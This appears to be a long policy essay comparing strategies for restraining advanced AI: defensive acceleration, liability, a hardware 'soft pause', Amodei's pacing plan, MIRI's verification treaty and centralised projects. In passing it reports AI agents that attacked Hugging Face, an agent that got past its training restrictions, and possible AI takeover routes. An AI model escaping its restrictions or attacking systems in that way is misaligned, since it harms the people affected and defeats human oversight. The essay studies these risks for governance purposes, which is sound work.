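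A related essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that nonproliferation takes great effort. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Nonproliferation was still only partly enforceable, and it depended on bombs needing enriched uranium. Model weights are files, so they are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

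Some supporters of defence are less suspicious of governments than Buterin is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes that the United States make defensive AI a pillar of national strategy, alongside export controls and ethical pledges. Such systems would learn the normal activity in, say, a payment network or a series of DNA orders, then flag and contain anything unusual before a person noticed it. Whoever ran such a system could also use its access to monitor the people it protects, and so would need the kind of oversight that Buterin hopes to make unnecessary.

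### If defence is not ready: liability

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from AI safety researchers. They said that people could build all these protections if they had fifty years to prepare, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, someone also has to slow the dangerous technology. In 2025 he accepted the point and offered two fallbacks.

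Buterin distrusts rules written around today's technology. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a strong model for a reported $6 million. Legal liability avoids this problem because it applies to harm, however someone causes it. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what a model does. A user who has to pay for the damage has a reason to choose AI that stays under close human direction. Some users are too poor or too anonymous for victims to sue, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that provide AI services and those that develop models.

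His most original suggestion is to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI system takes over a badly protected data centre and uses it in a catastrophic attack, the owner would have to pay part of the cost. This would give every large owner of computers a financial reason to install patches. It could also ruin a hospital that was itself a victim, unless courts took account of what the hospital could reasonably have done to protect its systems.

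A more basic problem with liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and nobody could collect if there were no survivors. Buterin also concedes that liability wouldn't cover armed forces, which he regards as the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

### If liability is not enough: the soft pause

Buterin's stronger fallback is the ability to switch off enough AI hardware to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A training run that takes three months today would take 30 months on a tenth of the hardware and 25 years on a hundredth. He calls this a "soft pause" because some computing would continue. It would apply to industrial AI chips but not consumer laptops.

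Manufacturers would add a small security chip to each industrial device. To keep running, the device would need weekly digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, the device would stop.

The same signatures would keep every machine running, so the three bodies would have no practical way to switch off a rival's data centre and spare a friend's. Buterin insists on this all-or-nothing design because governments usually exempt their own armed forces, and companies close to them, from safety rules. He also prefers it to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would win the race and then impose limits on China. An equal limit gives each side less reason to fear that a pause will leave it behind.

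The same design makes the switch disruptive to use. It would stop the AI that drug researchers rely on and the model that software makers use to find and repair flaws, while a criminal with an open-weight model on consumer hardware could carry on. A soft pause might therefore work well against an AI system that needs huge amounts of compute but poorly against a wave of ordinary cyberattacks. Chips sold before the scheme began would also fall outside it unless governments found and registered them.

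Buterin calls both fallbacks temporary and reckons that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Epoch AI measured a much shorter lag of a year for consumer hardware, although progress on small models would presumably slow down too if the data centres that train them were off. Either way, the pause is useful only if people use it to build defences. Buterin lists three ways AI might take over the world (hacking computers, releasing a plague and persuading people) and matches each with a form of defence. Such defences are much less certain to work against a superintelligence than against criminals, and with a superintelligence people may have only one chance to get them right.

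His longer-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at every step and later through devices that connect brains to computers. He admits that the later stages "get weird".

### Where the strategy breaks

Many protective tools can also be used to attack. *My techno-optimism* admits that the line between offensive and defensive technology is blurred, and the flaw-finding model can be used for both. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. The same model's hacking skills worried AISI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated,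 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

Slow adoption may do more damage than dual use, because publishing a fix can help attackers. Open-source projects often post a fix in their public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with the Firefox browser. For six releases, the model turned published fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A long adaptation buffer doesn't help here, because the danger begins when the project posts the fix. Releasing the update at the same time would help, and so would installing it automatically.

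The remaining weakness is funding, because a company can charge for a product it controls, but Buterin wants protection that nobody controls. He accepts that this undermines many ordinary business models. Work on clean air and on repairing open-source software is also underfunded, as resilience is in general.

Buterin has spent years on ways to fund such goods. Under quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations so that a project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. The formula rewards wide support, but Buterin reports that the rounds often became popularity contests. Visible applications did well, while the obscure software underneath them got nothing, even though a serious flaw in that software often does the most damage.

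In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers for pairs the jurors didn't examine, and the organisers give most weight to the models that agree best with the jury. This might direct money to neglected software, but it still needs a sponsor to provide the money.

### Who pays, and what exists

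Much of the early money came from a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, that Buterin received in 2021. It paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief began with emergency help during the pandemic and later supported medical research in India. Balvi funds defences against airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source. According to *My techno-optimism*, these projects include the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics.

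Investors have shown some interest too. In 2024 the 80,000 Hours podcast described a programme for defensive start-ups at Entrepreneur First, which helps founders start technology businesses. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the UK's first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Start-ups bring in private capital, but they need paying customers, so they are more likely to sell security to banks than clean air to schools.

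Some of the protection is already in everyday use, such as Community Notes, browser sandboxes and the security chips in phones, though most of it predates the term d/acc. Newer work includes government identity schemes that let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. The Next Web reports that the network company Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight AI models that search code for flaws. Even a volunteer project can use the published weights without asking permission, which is close to what Buterin had in mind.

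In other fields, d/acc has produced less of the openness Buterin wants. In early 2025 he wrote that the leading projects in most areas, including vaccines and brain–computer interfaces, were still proprietary. He thinks this reduces public trust in them and encourages teams to compete for a market when they should be trying to have protection ready in time. A proprietary vaccine can still save lives, but it leaves the public dependent on a few suppliers, and avoiding that kind of dependence was one of his reasons for proposing d/acc.

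## Pausing or slowing development, and verifying that it happens

Buterin would use his soft pause only if defences were not ready in time. Others want to slow frontier AI first, because they doubt that the defences will be ready or that any defence would work against a superintelligence. Their proposals would stop different things, which affects how much time each would gain and how anyone could check that companies and governments complied.

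### What a government could stop

Blocking the release of a model is the easiest measure to check, since a company can't secretly sell a product to the public. A block would keep the flaw-finding model away from criminals. But the company could still use the model to build a stronger one, and the model could get past its restrictions, as one of OpenAI's agents did during training in September.

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a limit on training runs is easier to enforce because it applies before the model exists. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, so inspectors only have to watch a limited number of large data centres. Once the model is trained, anyone can run it on a few chips, and inspectors would have to watch a great many small clusters. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem, because a government could delete every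 copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

Restrictions on research are harder to verify, because a few people can develop a better training method. Supporters of a long pause still want these restrictions, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips.

A waiting period restricts how a developer uses its own new model, but doesn't restrict training or release. Only someone with access to the developer's internal systems could tell whether it was complying.

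### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, and researchers would have had little to study. He compares research on those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

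Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that went much further, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The milder idea of pacing gained ground in 2026, when a website called Pacing the Frontier appeared in July and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay.

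He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states to the extent that they allow verification.

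Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position two days later. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping. It also quotes him as saying that companies should do what they can themselves before asking governments for help, which they would need most for international coordination.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a US law:

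- Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
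- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
- Companies meet set safety standards before they make their models more capable.

Anthropic has started to apply parts of this to itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also moved pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The company says that no incident prompted the delay and that it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone.

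OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would also rely on an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei would put his limits into law. OpenAI doesn't say who would verify the agreement or what would happen to a company that broke it.

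Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either plan. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much each of Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The first is an AI that fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

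| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. These figures are medians from wide distributions.

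A repeated wait can slow development more than a single postponement. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at the speed of unaided researchers, and each model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the next three models take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in all. With a two-month wait, researchers spend the first two months of each cycle working at the old speed, so the same models take 7, 4 and 2.5 months, or 13.5 in all. The wait adds a month per model, so its relative effect grows as development speeds up, from a sixth of the original time for the first model to two-thirds for the third.

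A postponed pretraining run delays the company only once, and when the run starts it benefits from any improvements its researchers have made to their methods in the meantime. This is probably why the postponement has so little weight in the model. Anthropic's extra security work may be worth more than the two or three days.

The estimates for the waiting period rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He also prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is safe enough to proceed with.

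Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time developers need. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and no proposal that applies only to American companies could provide that much time.

### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written a full draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The treaty would work like this:

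1. The United States and China form an Executive Council and recruit other states. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto the technical body that runs the scheme from day to day.
2. Within 120 days, each state registers every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and places it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private ownership.
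3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. They have few factories to watch, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips.
4. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
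5. Inspectors use cameras, power readings and visits to check that chips run existing models and don't train forbidden ones. They may also insist on slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a model but not for training a large one. If they still can't be sure, the owner has to switch the chips off.
6. States ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help developers to avoid the limits. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis, can continue. Inspectors interview researchers and keep track of where they work.
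7. If credible evidence points to a secret site, the Council can order an inspection, and the state has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
8. States respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if these fail, with other means of disrupting the project.

The limits in steps 2 and 4 fit together because a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that can stay unregistered, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is strict. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. People could keep using those models, but a new model could be trained with at most about a hundredth of the compute used for the largest ones.

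An inspection needs the agreement of both Council members, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues compensate for this weakness by letting each country's intelligence services investigate on their own and by protecting whistleblowers, including with offers of asylum. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but the other side would still have to decide how to respond, perhaps with little time.

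The paper also accepts substantial drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The paper admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, so it proposes building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency.

MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research distinguishes an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous development, from a "halt", the decision to use it. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still support building the switch. Barnett argues for building it to preserve the option of a halt. He classifies the ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible each one is. A state that refuses inspection may later allow it, but he considers the release of a dangerous model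 or the discovery of a better algorithm almost impossible to reverse.

### Plan A: slow development in public

MIRI's treaty tries to stop the research. A second design would publish it. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues of the AI Futures Project describe "Plan A", their recommended path, as a fictional history that they use to test whether the policy holds together:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
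2. All AI research becomes public. Each government can see what the other's companies are doing, which helps it to enforce the agreed restrictions.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so no single company or country has a secret lead.
4. The two sides deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". As in nuclear deterrence, each can put the other's data centres out of action, so neither gains by breaking the deal and racing ahead.
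5. Companies in several countries increase their models' capabilities slowly and together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Publishing research makes a secret project harder to justify, because its owners start out knowing no more than anyone else. It also avoids policing what scientists may say to one another. But it gives a secret project the best available methods, which the project would have to discover for itself under MIRI's treaty.

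Mutual destruction of compute lets each side enforce the deal without a court or a world government. It works only if each side can reach the other's chips, which would be much easier with large, known data centres than with hidden ones. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on facilities that hospitals and banks rely on. Buterin's soft pause avoids that danger by having every machine stop together.

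Larsen and colleagues recommend the plan but don't predict that it will happen, and in their story it succeeds "only in the nick of time". The 2029 start date looks late given METR's findings at Anthropic. If full recursive self-improvement arrives in 2027 or 2028, the two governments would have to reach the same agreement sooner and with less preparation.

### Hidden projects

Either deal would fail if one side built advanced AI in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, because of their size and electricity demand. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

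At the chip speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a site that might escape detection could easily break the treaty's limit. The same chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of today's largest runs, and even 10,000 chips would need about four months. The treaty is therefore better at preventing secret training runs far larger than today's than at preventing every secret violation.

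A cheater could also spread one training run over many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual flows of data between sites, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise these flows. A state may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centres even if it has nothing to hide, and the rival then can't tell whether it is complying.

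Secret research leaves fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations or chips. The small number of experts makes verification easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If many of those hundreds left their jobs and stopped publishing, other countries would probably notice.

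This method works only while research depends on people. Tracking job changes and interviewing researchers wouldn't reveal research that an AI did by itself. METR estimates that AI is already responsible for much of the speed-up at Anthropic, so the advantage of watching a few hundred people may not last long.

### Better algorithms and shrinking limits

Every year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed limit on training compute permits increasingly capable models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and, if efficiency improves threefold each year, would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

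Researchers disagree about how fast AI algorithms are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests with the compute used to train them, and its central estimate is sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines individual improvements in training methods and finds 2.1-fold a year.

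The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the compute needed for a given result to fall a hundredfold. After that time, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission under MIRI's treaty, would produce what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the treaty allows, would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
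|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (at least 1.2) |
| Barnett, range of published estimates | 3- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 4.2 years |

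*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gives the lowest estimate, attributes 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. If this is right, a limit on compute would also hold back much of what looks like algorithmic progress, and small clusters would benefit less than the table implies. Compute limits would then stay effective for considerably longer.

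Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that lowered its limits every year could keep up with a steady trend but might not anticipate such a jump.

For these reasons Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without such limits, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

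### The American lead and talks with China

If a country slows down alone, the time it gains is limited to its existing lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused. Researchers have measured a similar lag, four to seven months, between frontier models and open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. That measurement may understate the lead of the strongest unreleased American models.

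Pacing uses up the same lead as a pause, only more gradually. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. After a year, the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese have caught up. The frontier is then six months behind where it would have been, as it would be if the Americans had stopped for six months. This calculation changes if Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them down too.

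Amodei wants an extra year or two, so he needs either a longer lead over China or its cooperation. He hopes to lengthen the lead through export controls, which deny China the most advanced chips. These controls would also leave fewer chips in China to track down under a later treaty. But if pacing and export controls arrive together, the Chinese government may conclude that the American aim is to win.

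After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel can keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't verify that anyone has slowed down. It is closer to the confidence-building measures in the first stage of MIRI's plan.

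Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China made an agreement without worldwide enforcement, some other country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think most states would join because American and Chinese companies dominate the industry and because members could keep buying chips.

### When a pause ends

Progress could also build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Suppose a pause banned large runs for a year but let chip production and research continue at their old rates. The first run afterwards could use five times the compute and, on the threefold estimate, methods three times as efficient. That would be a fifteenfold jump in effective compute in a single step, and society would have to adapt to it without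 any intermediate models to serve as a warning.

The new model would arrive no earlier than it would have without a pause, so the jump wouldn't cancel out the delay. The danger is that nobody would have seen how slightly weaker models behave. The real jump would probably be smaller, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training.

The MIRI treaty reduces this problem by restricting research and allowing the Council to cap chip production. Plan A avoids a single restart because companies move forward in small steps throughout. Amodei's waiting periods are so short that little could accumulate during them.

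### Missiles and plutonium

Nuclear arms control offers both encouraging and discouraging precedents. One encouraging example is the START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads. The two governments exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons, carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues borrow several of these methods.

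START I worked between governments that deeply distrusted each other, as the parties to an AI treaty would. But missiles and their launchers are large enough for satellites to count, and each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating on a small scale would have gained it little. Satellites can also count data centres, but they can't see what software is running inside. Small-scale cheating could also matter more, because a rival that secretly developed superintelligence might need to cheat successfully only once.

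North Korea's nuclear programme shows that a treaty can fail without effective enforcement, even when inspections work. The country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the early 1990s foreign intelligence led the International Atomic Energy Agency to demand a special inspection for undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had more than ten years' warning, but neither negotiations nor sanctions stopped the programme.

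An AI treaty might provide much less warning, because a state that withdrew with its data centres intact could begin a forbidden training run within days. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and consider destroying the chips instead, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They reject this option because chips have so many good uses, so their treaty depends on other states acting quickly.

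### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) starts from the argument that safety work takes time, and that if people don't have enough time at some stage, they may build a system that destroys them. Using AI for the safety research would help, but that would take time too. In his view, anyone who accepts that this could happen and still rules out slowing down has no plan for surviving it.

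He therefore argues strongly for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would probably already be slowing down a good deal as it approached very powerful AI, even though this would delay its benefits.

Carlsmith's doubts are about what real governments would do. A complete stop, which he calls "red-lighting", is comparatively simple. It is harder to design a system that also allows safety research and approves further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). The countries involved would have to judge one another's models, and he finds it hard to see how they could do so without sharing valuable algorithms. Plan A accepts this disclosure by publishing everything, while MIRI's treaty postpones most of the problem. Carlsmith warns that a stop might fail after a year or two, and people would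 then have to solve the problem in a hurry.

He also thinks restraint could make the world less safe. International control tends to concentrate power in whoever runs it, and a badly designed slowdown could help authoritarian governments catch up. A slowdown that people saw as pointless might also cause a backlash and make a later, more necessary one impossible. He still supports restraint in principle, and these objections are mostly reasons to design it carefully.

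### Whether to stop alone

Supporters of a global pause disagree about what a careful company or country should do until there is one. The writer Scott Alexander criticises a position he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". People who hold it want careful companies to stop and their employees to resign, even if everyone else continues.

Alexander favours a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, the best hope is for companies that understand the danger to stay at the frontier, where they can work on alignment and influence what others do. He says that if those companies stop and their most worried employees leave, less careful people will build superintelligence. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25% and thinks a really good version of this fallback would succeed at least 90% of the time.

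Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely enough for the fallback to matter, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped. But he doubts that one more resignation, or one more company stopping, would do net harm, because people who quit and explain why make the public and politicians take notice. His moral argument is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would do it" isn't good enough.

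Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the fallback is worth little, and so not much is lost by stopping alone. In Alexander's view, a careful company that leaves the frontier gives up a good chance of preventing a disaster.

The events of 2026 give some evidence about whether other companies follow one that holds back. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise. Stopping is much more burdensome. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. So precautions that impose little burden can spread by example, but there is little sign yet that a burdensome stop would.

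Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This limits what the country could lose by stopping first, but the American government would have to recognise within a few months if negotiations had failed, while its lead was shrinking.

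## Centralised control: one project or one authority

Under Lifland's plan, American companies would resume work only as fast as they needed to stay ahead of China, so someone would need the authority to set their pace. Centralised control would create that authority. Supporters of centralised control disagree about whether the authority should build frontier AI itself or only decide who may build it, and whether it should answer to one government or to many.

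### Three designs

The best-known case for a national project is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to take charge of the leading laboratories' work once officials grasp its military importance, perhaps through contracts like those it has with arms manufacturers, and to move the core researchers to a secure site. The idea has some official support, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

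An international laboratory would take frontier AI development away from national governments too. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on it. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose for its treaty, and cloud-computing companies would block larger runs. Members would also track advanced chips and deny them to non-member countries.

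MAGIC's researchers would work on computers not connected to the internet. They would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. They would start with models at the level of GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe, then increase capability slowly. They would stop and wait if they had no such proof. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, adds that a worldwide cap on compute would free the laboratory from having to race anyone.

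All members would share the benefits, starting with medical and scientific discoveries, but only a small, vetted group would do the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how governments would agree to this. They also admit that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

A licensing authority would approve or forbid other developers' training runs without building AI itself. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a two-level system in a footnote, in which training runs above a lower threshold need monitoring and audits, and those above a higher one are forbidden by default. This would become a licensing system if the authority could approve some runs above the higher threshold. Amodei's proposed law is close to licensing, because the government could block a training run after testing.

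| Design | What others give up | Who holds the models | What keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Companies lose control of their best models and research | The government, or a contractor under its direction | Secrecy, export controls and a faster pace |
| International laboratory | All states and companies give up frontier training | The consortium | A worldwide ban on large training runs, and chip controls |
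| Licensing authority | Companies can no longer decide alone when to train | The companies | Refusal of a licence; for foreign developers, export controls or a treaty |

The model that finds software flaws would have a different owner under each form of centralised control. A national project could repair American software first. MAGIC would have to vet the model's findings before releasing them, and software makers would have to wait for them. A licensing authority could let the developer keep the model on condition that it gave defenders access first.

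Some designs fall between these. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one version in detail, though its author calls it work in progress. In a related Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the body that Western governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, which might suit allies who want a share of the returns and a vote.

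### The urn of inventions

The most fundamental argument for central control is about technology in general. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black one so far only through luck. An atomic bomb happens to need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

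He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which the world is in today, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

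Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- In Type 1 ("easy nukes"), mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious individuals are enough to cause it.
- In Type 2a ("safe first strike"), powerful actors such as states have strong reasons to do something devastating, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- In Type 2b ("worse global warming"), very many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the total is ruinous.
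- In Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology has a hidden danger, and people who believe it is safe set off a disaster by accident.

Advanced AI could fit several of these types. A model that helped anyone make a plague would be Type 1, and a race between states to build superintelligence looks like Type 2a. Bostrom gives a hypothetical example similar to such a race, in which the Manhattan Project's scientists calculate a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They might test it anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait.

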